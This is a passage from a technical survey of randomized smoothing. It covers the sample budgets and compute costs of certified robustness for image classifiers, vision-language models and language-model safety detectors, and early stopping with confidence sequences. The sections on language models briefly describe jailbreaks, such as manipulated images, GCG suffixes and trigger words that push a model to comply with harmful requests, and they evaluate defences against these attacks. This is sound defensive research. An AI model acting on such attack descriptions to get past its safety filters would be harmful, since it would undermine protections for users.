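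At radius 1.5 the comparison is much less certain. The newer method certified 38.1%, compared with 39.8% for the best earlier method. Its noise level must have been at least σ = 0.5, and the accuracy listed beside this result matches σ = 0.5, so the radius is 3σ. Certifying that radius allows only 0.03% of the votes to go to other labels with 10,000 samples, compared with about 0.1% with 100,000. The larger budget might add about two percentage points, judging by how quickly certified accuracy falls with radius for a Gaussian-trained classifier. That would be enough to reverse the ranking if the earlier method already used 100,000 samples.

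At radius 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, while earlier methods reached up to 23.4%. Certifying this radius requires σ = 1, so the radius is again 3σ, and more samples would again add only about two points, a small part of the gap. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the diffusion model, which tends to add false details to very noisy images.

Average certified radii are harder to correct, because they combine inputs at every distance from the limit. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the two best methods differ by 0.003. Going from 10,000 samples to 100,000 raises the average by about 4%, or 0.03 for these methods, according to the formula of Seferis and colleagues. It raises the radius of an image with unanimous votes by 19%. Ranking methods by such small differences is meaningful only if they all used the same n, α and σ. Jeong and Shin met this condition by running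 every method in their main comparison with 10,000 samples.

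## What does it cost to certify one input?

With n = 100,000 noise samples, CERTIFY needs 100,100 forward passes for one input, including the 100 that choose the candidate label. Without smoothing, the base classifier would need one forward pass to label the input. Counting the votes and computing the lower confidence bound add almost no computation, so certifying an input takes about n times as much computation as a single forward pass.

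### Total computation and waiting time

The noisy copies are independent, so a user can divide them among several graphics processors (GPUs) and add up the votes at the end. This shortens the wait but leaves the total computation unchanged. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* reports that standard smoothing took 27 seconds per ImageNet image on four V100 GPUs, or 108 GPU-seconds in total. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card, though the match is this close partly by luck because the cards differ.

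A research group can also certify several inputs at once. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies models that predict numbers instead of labels. Each certificate used 10,000 samples and took 5 to 10 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU. All 500 certificates took one to two GPU-hours, and spreading the inputs over a cluster shortened the wait for results.

*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, recommends comparing methods by hardware needs, computing time and how far they can run in parallel. It also warns that GPU memory limits the size of the models users can certify. But a larger sample budget doesn't need more memory, because a GPU can process the noisy copies of the input in batches.

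### Measured times

The table shows times for standard smoothing with 100,000 samples per image. The 2019 figures are from Cohen and colleagues and the 2026 figures from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*.

| Images | Base classifier | Hardware | Year | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | RTX 2080 Ti | 2019 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | A100 | 2026 | 9.8 s |
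| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | Jetson Orin Nano | 2026 | 91.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | Raspberry Pi 4 | 2026 | 690.9 s |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | RTX 2080 Ti | 2019 | 110 s |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | A100 | 2026 | 123.5 s |

Certification is still slow on newer hardware. On CIFAR-10, the time to certify one input with the same type of network fell by only a third. On ImageNet, it rose, probably because ViT-B/16 is larger than ResNet-50.

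Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at 110 seconds each, which took about 15 GPU-hours for each noise level. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. At 110 seconds per image, the total is 1,528 hours, or 64 days on one GPU, and testing three noise levels would triple it.

### Adding a denoiser

Many recent systems remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, which adds computation to every vote. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters as the denoiser and a classifier with 305 million. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 at a batch size of 32. That figure probably refers to a whole batch, in which case one certificate with 10,000 samples takes about 8 minutes. If it refers to each noisy copy, the certificate takes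 more than four hours.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, measured a similar time with the same denoiser. Their method denoises each copy, adds a little fresh noise to the result several times, and combines the classifier's outputs into one vote. On one RTX A6000, the time per image depended on how many times they ran the classifier for each vote:

| Classifier runs per vote | CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples | ImageNet, 10,000 samples |
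|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 s | 564 s |
| 5 | 125 s | 608 s |
| 21 | 240 s | 776 s |

Denoising took 90 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 553 seconds on ImageNet. On ImageNet, that was 98% of the total time when the classifier ran once per vote. Each vote took about 56 milliseconds, roughly fifty times as long as in the 2019 ImageNet test. At that rate, certifying a single image with 100,000 samples would take over an hour and a half, which is probably why both groups used only 10,000 for ImageNet.

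Repeated denoising takes even longer. DensePure denoises each copy in several steps, repeats this with different random seeds and takes a majority vote. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that it took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 samples on an A800 GPU.

Lei and colleagues train one model to classify noisy images directly, without a separate denoiser. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues, with 1/85 of the computation. High certified accuracy therefore doesn't require running a compute-heavy denoiser for every vote, although the new model needs its own training.

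### Why a label costs less than a radius

Predicting the smoothed classifier's label takes far less time than certifying a radius. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues predicted the label of an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, about 1/700 of the time certification took. The prediction procedure abstained on 12% of the images.

To return a label, the prediction algorithm only has to establish that the leading label is more probable than the runner-up. If the two were equally likely, 11 votes between them would all go to the same label with probability 2 × (1/2)¹¹, which is just under 0.001, so 11 agreeing votes are enough to return a label at α = 0.001.

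Certifying a large radius requires evidence that f very rarely gives noisy copies of the input another label. To certify a radius of 4σ, the user has to show that this happens for at most about 3 in 100,000 copies, which takes at least 218,000 samples.

Identifying the most common label takes many noise samples only when the vote is close, and these close votes cause the abstentions. If two labels split the votes 60 to 40, it takes roughly 270 samples to identify the leader at α = 0.001. At 51 to 49, it takes about 27,000, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the lead.

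### The price of a larger radius

The radius limit grows so slowly with the number of samples that each equal increase in radius takes much more computation than the last. The next table assumes unanimous votes and α = 0.001. It uses two speeds, 1.1 milliseconds per vote for ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 2019 and the 56 milliseconds per vote that Zhang and colleagues needed with a denoiser. The number of samples starts at 1,000 and increases tenfold with each row.

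| Sample budget (n) | Time, ResNet-50 | Time with denoiser | Increase in radius limit | Extra time per 0.1σ, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 s | 9.4 min | 0.74σ | 1.3 s |
| 100,000 | 110 s | 94 min | 0.61σ | 16 s |
| 1,000,000 | 18 min | 16 hours | 0.54σ | 3 min |
| 10,000,000 | 3.1 hours | 6.5 days | 0.48σ | 34 min |

The computing time needed to add another 0.1σ to the largest certifiable radius rises more than elevenfold from one row to the next. With σ = 0.5, going from 100,000 samples to a million adds 16 minutes per image and raises that radius by 0.27.

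Most inputs gain less, because their votes are split. For an input with p_A = 0.99, 100,000 samples already certify a radius within about 0.04σ of the full radius, so the additional 16 minutes could add no more than that.

Greater confidence takes relatively few extra samples. After unanimous votes, doubling n is enough to reduce α from 0.001 to one in a million without shrinking the certified radius, whereas *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes networks whose guarantees need no sampling, argues that greater confidence would take significantly more noisy copies.

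The cost of a smaller budget depends on which radius the user wants. Zhang and colleagues tested a cheaper version of their method on ImageNet, with 2,000 denoised copies instead of 10,000 and 5 classifier runs per copy instead of 21. By their timings, this reduces the time per image from about 13 minutes to 2. The table shows certified accuracy with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images:

| Radius | 10,000 copies, 21 runs each | 2,000 copies, 5 runs each | Loss in percentage points |
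|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 54.8% | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 44.2% | 42.4% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 36.8% | 30.2% | 6.6 |
| 2.0 | 28.6% | 26.8% | 1.8 |
| 2.5 | 25.0% | 21.0% | 4.0 |

Most of the large loss at radius 1.5 comes from the radius limit. At σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.60 with 10,000 samples but only 1.35 with 2,000. The 2,000-sample version therefore has to use σ = 1 for radius 1.5, and at that noise level even the 10,000-sample version certifies only 32.8% of the images. At radius 1, both versions can use σ = 0.5, and cutting the time by five sixths lowers the share of images certified by less than two percentage points.

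### Certifying a test set once

Researchers certify a test set to measure how robust a classifier is. They run the computation only once per classifier and noise level, and can wait hours or days for the result. Carlini and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 100,000 noise samples each. At the 825 samples per second they report for an A100, this takes about 340 GPU-hours for each noise level.

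According to *LipNeXt*, most evaluations have been limited to at most 1,000 images because sampling takes so much computation. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* used a single A100 to certify 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 samples per image.

A small test set makes certified accuracy less precise. If the measured value is 49% on 500 randomly chosen images, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on all 50,000. Differences of one or two points between methods on 500 images may therefore be due to chance, although comparing the methods on the same images reduces this problem.

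For the same computation, a group could certify 5,000 images with 10,000 samples each instead of 500 images with 100,000 each, which would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points. This seems better for radii up to about 2σ, where the extra samples per image add little, but it is a bad choice near or above 3.20σ, the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify.

Rough estimates are enough when nobody will rely on the individual radii. To train the part of their dual method that chooses a noise level, Sun and colleagues had to compare each training image's radii at several values of σ. They used 100 samples for each comparison and found that this greatly reduced the computation needed for training, with little loss in performance.

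### Certifying every input in service

A deployed system has to classify a new set of noise samples for every input. Suppose a service receives a million ImageNet-sized images a day and uses the ResNet-50 and the graphics card from 2019. Without smoothing, one card could label them all in about 18 minutes. Predicting the smoothed labels with 100 samples per image would take two cards, and certifying every image with 100,000 samples would take about 1,300 cards running continuously. Certifying with 1,000 samples would take 13 cards, but no radius could exceed 2.46σ.

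Such a service may not need to certify every image. Predicting a label takes little computation, and the certified accuracy on a test set already estimates how often the smoothed classifier is both correct and robust on similar images. However, the user can't tell from this average which images are robust. A certificate for a particular image guarantees that if an attacker has altered it by less than the certified radius, g would have given the original the same label. A service could predict labels for all images and certify only the few on which an important decision depends.

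Some uses also allow very little time for each input, such as autonomous driving and speech recognition, the examples Park and colleagues give. A camera that takes 30 images a second allows 33 milliseconds for each, enough for about 30 forward passes at the 2019 speed. Even if all 30 votes agree, the certified radius is at most 0.82σ. Finishing 100,000 passes in that time would take about 3,300 of the same cards.

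*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* emphasises robots and vehicles that have to certify their decisions on board, where renting more GPUs doesn't help. Small devices can do little to shorten the wait because they lack the memory and processing power to run many noisy copies of an input at once. The Raspberry Pi in the table of measured times took more than 11 minutes to certify one CIFAR-10 image with SqueezeNet, even though the network is small and the image is only 32 by 32 pixels.

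Even 100 passes can make a detector slower than its alternatives. *EXE-Bench* (2026) compared malware detectors for Windows, and those that use randomized smoothing were the slowest because they classify each file 100 times. The fastest detectors classify a fixed set of small pieces of the file, 12 in one case. This took less time than a single pass over the whole file because each piece is so small.

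Extra computation up front can be worthwhile under high traffic if it reduces the computation needed for each certificate. Park and colleagues train a second model to predict the vote shares. Compared with drawing 10,000 samples per input, their method saves computation overall after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. A service with a million inputs a day would reach that number within a few hours, but a researcher with 500 test images would spend more computation on training than the method saved.

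## What does the sample requirement mean for vision-language and language models?

Large language models need billions of operations to process a single word, so using as many noise samples as is common for image classifiers takes a lot of computation. These models also write answers instead of returning labels, so the smoothing procedure has to sort the answers into categories before it can count votes. An attacker can change words as well as pixels.

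### The price of one vote

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, some of which may represent an image, one pass takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. An H100, a data-centre GPU, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the pass takes 0.04 seconds.

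If the model only has to output "safe" or "unsafe", this is nearly the whole cost of a vote. A written answer of 200 tokens adds 20% more operations, and a second model then has to judge it. If the judge has 9 billion parameters and reads the answer plus 200 tokens of instructions, the vote takes 0.066 seconds in total. The table assumes that an H100 rents for $3 an hour:

| Sample budget (n) | GPU-hours, one label | Price | GPU-hours, written answer and judge | Price |
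|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | $0.003 | 0.002 | $0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | $0.33 | 0.18 | $0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | $3.33 | 1.8 | $5.50 |

The cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about nine times as much per label as the 8-billion-parameter model. The cost also grows with the length of the answer. If the smaller model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gives a label, 100,000 samples take 12 GPU-hours, or $37.

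Generating tokens also uses the GPU less efficiently, because the model produces them one after another. If generation ran at only 10% of the GPU's maximum speed, each vote with a written answer would take about a third longer. Processing many noisy copies together reduces this slowdown.

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed 156 seconds on an H100 to collect 10,000 votes from LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels combinations of image and text as safe or unsafe. This is the same order of magnitude as the 400 seconds in the example above for the same number of labels.

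### Turning answers into votes

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt and generate a text answer. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image but not the text, so its certificates cover only attacks on the image.

Seferis and colleagues use a second model as a judge to assign answers to labels, because otherwise two refusals with different wording would count as votes for different labels. The judge can sort answers into harmful and harmless, or match a robot's output to a fixed list of commands. For open-ended questions, it compares each new answer with the earlier ones and starts a new group if none has the same meaning. The group with the most answers is then the prediction.

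In the open-ended version, the groups depend on which answers come first, so the votes are not strictly independent. A user could avoid this by choosing one reference answer from a first batch, as CERTIFY chooses its candidate label, and then asking the judge whether each new answer means the same as the reference.

The judge can make mistakes. Suppose a share p of the answers is harmless and the judge reverses the correct verdict with probability ε, whichever verdict is correct. It then labels a share q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε as harmless. Solving for p gives the paper's correction,

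p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

into which Seferis and colleagues put the Clopper–Pearson bound for q. They assume two classes of answers and an ε below 1/2.

The correction raises the bound whenever q is above 1/2, so it is safe only if ε is known exactly. Suppose the judge is perfect and p is 0.95, but the user cautiously enters an error rate ε of 4%. With many samples, the formula returns about 0.989, and the certified radius is 39% too large. After 1,000 unanimous votes, an ε of 1% gives a probability above 1.

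Seferis and colleagues also prove that the uncorrected bound for q is valid if ε is unknown but below 1/2. Using that bound is the better choice, although it still relies on equal error rates in both directions. Suppose a judge misses 40% of harmful answers and never labels a harmless answer harmful. If 80% of the answers are harmful, the judge labels 52% of all answers harmless, so the majority verdict is wrong.

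A safer correction needs only an upper limit ε on the share of harmful answers that the judge misses. Then 1 − p is at most (1 − q)/(1 − ε). With ε = 5% and 1,000 unanimous votes, the correction lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 2.46σ to 2.44σ. A guarantee about the judge's verdict needs no correction, because the model and the judge together count as one base classifier in the theorem.

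### Do 100 samples suffice for a vision-language model?

Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 9B as the judge. They used a published collection of harmful prompts, such as requests for instructions on how to rob a bank. In the original attack, a manipulated image makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The certificate shows that the majority verdict stays "harmless" for every image within the radius. The tests used σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and up to 10,000 samples.

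The abstract says that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples suffice "with minimal loss". The measured loss is considerable. The table compares it with the scaling formula from 2024, which the new paper derives under weaker assumptions, and with the radius limit:

| Budgets compared | Share of the average radius kept, measured | By the formula | By the radius limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 instead of 1,000 | about 60% | 56% | 61% |
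| 100 instead of 10,000 | about 50% | 49% | 47% |

The new paper's formula uses z_α = 3.29, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. The formula and the radius limit predict similar shares, and the measured values are only approximate, so the comparison doesn't show whether LLaVA's votes were mostly split or mostly unanimous. The difference matters when extrapolating to 100,000 samples. If an input's votes are unanimous at both sample counts being compared, 1,000 samples give 65% of the radius that 100,000 would give, and 100 samples give only 39%.

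At σ = 0.5, 100 votes can certify a radius of at most 0.75 even if they are unanimous, so they are not enough for a user who needs a radius of 1.

The claim holds better for small radii. To certify a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.5, 84 of 100 votes have to agree, or about 69.6% of 100,000. Only inputs with a top-class probability between roughly 0.70 and 0.84 are likely to lose their certificate with 100 samples instead of 100,000. Seferis and colleagues found that using 80 to 100 samples lost about 10% of the certified accuracy obtained with 1,000, and about 15% of that obtained with 10,000. A few samples can also show that more would not help. For one prompt, the model gave mostly harmful answers, and no number of samples would have certified it as harmless.

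At σ = 0.5, even the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is too small to cover a change of one brightness level in every colour value of a 336 by 336 image. The certificates therefore rule out attacks that change a few pixels strongly or many pixels very slightly, but not every attack that a person would fail to notice.

On four A100s, running up to about 50 samples took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single answer, because the GPUs could process all the copies at once. Running 100 samples took 2.8 seconds, and running 1,000 took 38 seconds. The first 50 samples use GPU capacity that might otherwise be idle, but a commercial service fills that capacity with other users' requests, as Seferis and colleagues note. At the speed measured for 1,000 samples, 100,000 would take about 4.2 GPU-hours per prompt.

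### Certificates for changed words

Several recent methods certify language models against attackers who replace words or append a suffix that makes the model ignore its safety training. Chen and colleagues, whose rule for masking words appeared earlier, certify safety detectors, language models that label requests as harmful or harmless. Delattre and colleagues cover attacks on an image and its text together. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace words with synonyms. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to recognise harmful requests with many tokens missing.

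| Method | Noise | n | α | Reported average certificate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Masks or replaces random tokens | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2.02 replaced tokens or a suffix of 6.41 | A million detector runs per request |
| Delattre and colleagues | Gaussian noise on the image, random tokens in the suffix | 10,000 | 0.01 | Image radius 3.76 with one added token, or a suffix of 3.07 | About 500 s per input on an H100 |
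| Wang and colleagues | Replaces random words with synonyms | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.16 to 3.51 words | 1,000 model queries per input |
| Cheng and colleagues | Hides random tokens | 100,000 | 0.001 | 14.6 tokens | 450 H100-hours for all tests |

The certificates are not directly comparable, because the methods use different thresholds and some of the guarantees are doubtful.

### Lowering the threshold

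Chen and colleagues mask only 10% to 25% of the tokens in most tests. A majority vote would certify nothing at these rates, so they lower the threshold, as Huang and colleagues did for malware. They flag a request as harmful if the detector flags more than a tiny share τ of its noisy copies.

As with Gaussian noise, the worst detector recognises the harmful request only in the texts whose probability the attack reduces most. An algorithm finds this detector by sorting the noisy texts by how much rarer the attack makes them and adding them in that order until their total probability before the attack reaches p_A. Chen and colleagues point out that this is the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of fixed capacity with the most valuable items for their weight.

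The threshold τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ comes from the same formula as the radius limit. If a detector raises no false alarm on 100,000 noisy copies of a harmless request, its false-alarm rate is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, with 99% confidence. Justifying a lower threshold would require more samples.

For masking, d changed tokens are harmless if β^d is greater than τ + 1 − α^(1/n), where β is the masking rate. The table gives the largest such d at α = 0.01 beside the average suffix length that Chen and colleagues certified with Llama-3-8B:

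| Masking rate (β) | Limit, n = 10,000 | Limit, n = 100,000 | Limit, n = 1,000,000 | Limit, any n | Average certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 12.35 |

The averages are close to the limits for a million samples, so most requests probably got nearly unanimous votes. More samples can't help any further unless they also justify a lower threshold. (The paper's section on limitations gives a ten times higher threshold for β = 0.25, but that would allow a suffix of at most 5 tokens.)

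For replaced words, meaning often limits the certified radius more tightly than the number of samples does. Changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", and a good detector should then change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average request in their test set can tolerate 2.12 replaced tokens before its meaning changes. With GPT-4o as the detector, they certified 2.02, which left almost no room for a larger radius.

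The limit also appears with longer requests. When each request was repeated five times, it could tolerate an estimated 14.6 replacements. Masking at a rate of 0.1 certified only 3.88 replacements on average, just below the limit of 4, and a rate of 0.25 certified 6.84, just below the limit of 7.

### Who pays for a low threshold?

Chen and colleagues argue that the large number of samples doesn't affect practical use, because developers certify the detector once and users then need only a constant amount of computation. But that constant is large when the threshold is so low. After an attack of the certified size, the detector may recognise the request in barely more than 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the noisy copies, so the filter must check about 100,000 copies of every request to have a 99% chance of at least one detection. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the small threshold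 requires a large sample and limits practical use.

Delattre and colleagues use the same threshold, which has a dramatic effect on the image radius. For Gaussian noise and a threshold τ, the radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

At τ = 1/2 the second term is zero. At τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ it adds 3.91σ to the radius of every input, which raises the limit for 10,000 samples at α = 0.01 from 3.31σ to 7.22σ. The method's average image radius without text attacks is 3.99 at σ = 1. An input needs a lower bound on p_A of only 0.53 to reach that radius. For a typical input, the main obstacle is that LLaVA-Guard fails to classify many of the noisy copies as unsafe, rather than the sample budget.

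These tests used internet memes in which the image and the text are each harmless but the combination is hateful. Certifying the two parts separately would miss this, and Delattre and colleagues prove that two separate certificates can't simply be combined. Their joint certificate reduces the radius only slightly when the attacker appends tokens, though the averages for that test leave out inputs that none of the methods could certify. When the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the text, the joint certificate covers only 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for a certificate that assumes an unchanged image.

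They also attacked their own filter. Attacks of the certified size raised the rate of "safe" verdicts to about 74%, and four extra tokens raised it to 90%. A majority vote would have let such requests through, but the low threshold stops them. A filter would need far fewer than 100,000 copies to do this, because at a rate of 90%, 100 copies almost always include an "unsafe" verdict. The large number is needed only to protect against the worst attack that the theorem allows, which may be much stronger than any attack people can find.

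### When too many words survive the noise

Cheng and colleagues report much larger certificates with a majority vote. They hide random tokens of the user's request, leave the fixed parts of the prompt intact, and fine-tune Llama-3-8B to judge the incomplete requests. At their preferred setting, the model receives 70% of the tokens.

Under their theorem as stated, the answer can't change if p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the probability that the noise hides every changed token. But the condition they actually prove is p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ). Since the left side can't exceed 1, this condition can hold only if ρ is above one half. If the model sees 70% of the tokens, the noise hides a single changed token only 30% of the time, so not even a one-token change can be certified. For example, if a model obeys any request containing a particular trigger word, an added trigger word would survive in 70%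 of the copies, and obeying would win the vote.

The table compares the paper's median certificates with the limits from both conditions for very long requests. Shorter requests have the same or lower limits.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median | Limit by the stated condition, n = 100,000 | Limit by the proof, any n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
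| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 |

At 70% and 50%, the reported medians are impossible even under the stated condition. More samples can't make these certificates valid, because the noise leaves too many tokens visible. Certifying up to six changes would require the model to work with only 10% of the tokens, and at that setting its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from about 68% to 34%.

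The defence may still be useful. In tests, it cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that optimises a suffix automatically, from 84.2% to 1.2%. These tests covered only one kind of attack and do not provide a guarantee.

Wang and colleagues shorten the text to its most important words, replace some of them with synonyms, and discard noisy copies whose meaning differs from the main group's. Using a dictionary of synonyms instead of a language model to create the copies made the process about 6.8 times faster. With ChatGPT-3.5 they certified an average of 1.58 words on film reviews, 3.51 on news and 1.16 on school mathematics problems.

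With 1,000 samples and α = 0.05, the bound after a unanimous vote is within half a percentage point of 1, so more samples would hardly increase these radii. Whether the guarantee holds is a larger concern than the sample count. The proof requires noisy copies of the original and attacked texts to be equally likely to get each label once the noise covers all the changed words. Masking those words achieves this, but a synonym of the attacker's word still reveals something about that word. The paper reduces the assumed effect of an attack by a factor γ for the stability of the replacements, so the guarantee depends on how accurate γ is. The certificate also applies to the shortened text, and an attacker who changes the full text might change which words remain.

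*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines a random choice of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Its certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker changes and how far their embeddings move. This makes sense because replacing "big" with "large" should count for less than replacing it with "not". But the attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes to a word. If the smallest useful replacement moves an embedding by D, certifying against it with Gaussian noise and a majority vote requires a σ of at least D/2.46 with 1,000 samples or D/3.81 with 100,000, at α = 0.001.

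### Audits and live traffic

A company that trains vision-language models can easily afford to use certification as a test before release. Suppose the audit set contains 500 pairs, each with an image and a harmful prompt, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful. At the costs in the first table, the audit takes about 92 GPU-hours, or $275, with 10,000 samples per pair, and costs $2,750 with 100,000.

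The audit can establish how often the model's refusals withstand small changes to the image. It provides little evidence about attacks that use a different prompt, and Chen and colleagues note that their text certificates don't cover long, natural-sounding prompts that people write to deceive a model. Open-ended answers are also hard to certify, because if a question has many good answers with different meanings, there may be no group of answers that gets half of the votes, however many samples are drawn.

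Certifying every request in a live service is far more expensive. For a million requests a day with written answers and a judge, the number of H100s running continuously would be:

| Samples per request | H100s needed | Radius limit at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without smoothing or a judge | fewer than 1 | none |
| 100 | 76 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 760 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 7,600 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 76,000 | 3.81σ |

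A robot that has to choose its next movement can't wait for many samples. In the tests with LLaVA, 50 samples took 1.6 seconds on four GPUs, and 50 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 1.13σ. Short commands would take less time to generate than full sentences, but the limit on the radius for 50 samples would be the same.

Certifying a few important decisions is more realistic. For example, before an AI system makes a large payment based on a scanned invoice, it could spend $0.55 on 10,000 votes about whether the invoice is genuine. This would take about seven seconds on 100 GPUs.

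## Can any method get past the limit, or only use fewer samples beneath it?

After a unanimous vote, no valid rule that uses only the votes can prove that the top-class probability is above α^(1/n), except by a lucky random draw. A new method can still certify radii below the limit with fewer samples, use information beyond the votes, or change the noise or the guarantee. A reader can tell which of these it does by checking what it certifies when f gives every noisy copy the same label.

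### Stopping early

Suppose a user only wants to know whether an input is robust at radius 0.5. CERTIFY runs f on all 100,000 noisy copies, even if the first 50 are enough to answer the question. But the user can't simply recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stop when it is high enough. The bound exceeds p_A with probability at most α if the user fixes n in advance. Checking it repeatedly creates more chances for error, so the probability that it is too high at least once can exceed α.

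Voráček solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a bound after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these bounds are correct at once, so the user can stop at any time, for any reason.

One of Voráček's two versions updates the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on. The k-th update may fail with probability α/(k(k+1)), and these probabilities add up to at most α however long the user continues. Updating after every vote would split α into far more pieces. The last bound remains valid between updates and always uses at least about half of the votes.

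The other version is a betting game. For each possible value p, an imaginary gambler bets on every vote at odds that are fair if p_A equals p. A correct bet on the candidate label pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake. If p_A equals p, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. When a gambler who started with $1 reaches $1,000, the user can rule out that value of p at α = 0.001. After k votes for the candidate out of t, the gambler stakes (k + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on the candidate and the rest against it. This strategy doesn't depend on p, so the user can calculate the winnings for every p from a single run of votes.

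After n unanimous votes, the winnings against p are about 1/(pⁿ√(πn)), so the lower confidence bound is roughly

(α/√(πn))^(1/n).

The freedom to stop at any time therefore costs as much as dividing α by √(πn). For n = 100,000 that divisor is 560, and the radius limit falls from 3.81σ to 3.65σ. With the doubling version, the update at 131,072 votes gets α/306, which lowers the limit there from 3.88σ to 3.73σ. The next table shows how many agreeing votes each radius takes at α = 0.001:

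| Target radius | n fixed in advance | Betting, free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 55 |
| 2σ | 301 | 459 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 | about 8,900 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 | about 441,000 |

Some loss is unavoidable if the procedure can make mistakes at earlier looks, because the chance of those mistakes counts toward the same α. The loss can be tiny: reserving 90% of α for a final look at 100,000 votes lowers the limit there by less than 0.01σ. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) checks the votes after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples and gives each look a quarter of α. The limit at the last look is 3.81σ, because the extra 20,000 votes make up for splitting α.

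For small radii, early stopping saves a great deal. Voráček measured the average number of samples needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiably robust at a given radius, with σ = 1:

| Radius | Horváth and colleagues | Doubling | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

These radii are far below the limit for 100,000 samples. A radius of 0.5σ only requires p_A to be above 0.69, and 19 votes are enough to show this if they all agree and n is fixed in advance. An image needs many votes only if its p_A is just above or just below 0.69.

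The reduction in samples disappears when the user wants a precise estimate instead of a yes-or-no answer. To narrow p_A down to an interval of width 0.01, both of Voráček's methods needed almost 200,000 samples on average, about twice the usual number. That interval is still too wide for the inputs nearest the limit, since p_A between 0.99 and 1 means a radius anywhere from 2.33σ to infinity.

Early stopping without a confidence sequence can be invalid. Park and colleagues tested a simpler rule, inspired by Voráček's work, that checks the votes up to ten times, stops when more votes seem unlikely to help, and then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound. Because the stopping point depends on the votes, the failure probability is only guaranteed to be below 10α.

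### A different budget for each input

A user who wants the largest radius for every input can't stop sampling at a fixed target. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead sets a sample budget for each input. The method uses a first batch of votes to estimate p_A roughly, then uses that estimate to calculate how many samples are needed to keep the expected loss of radius below a chosen amount, and draws that many.

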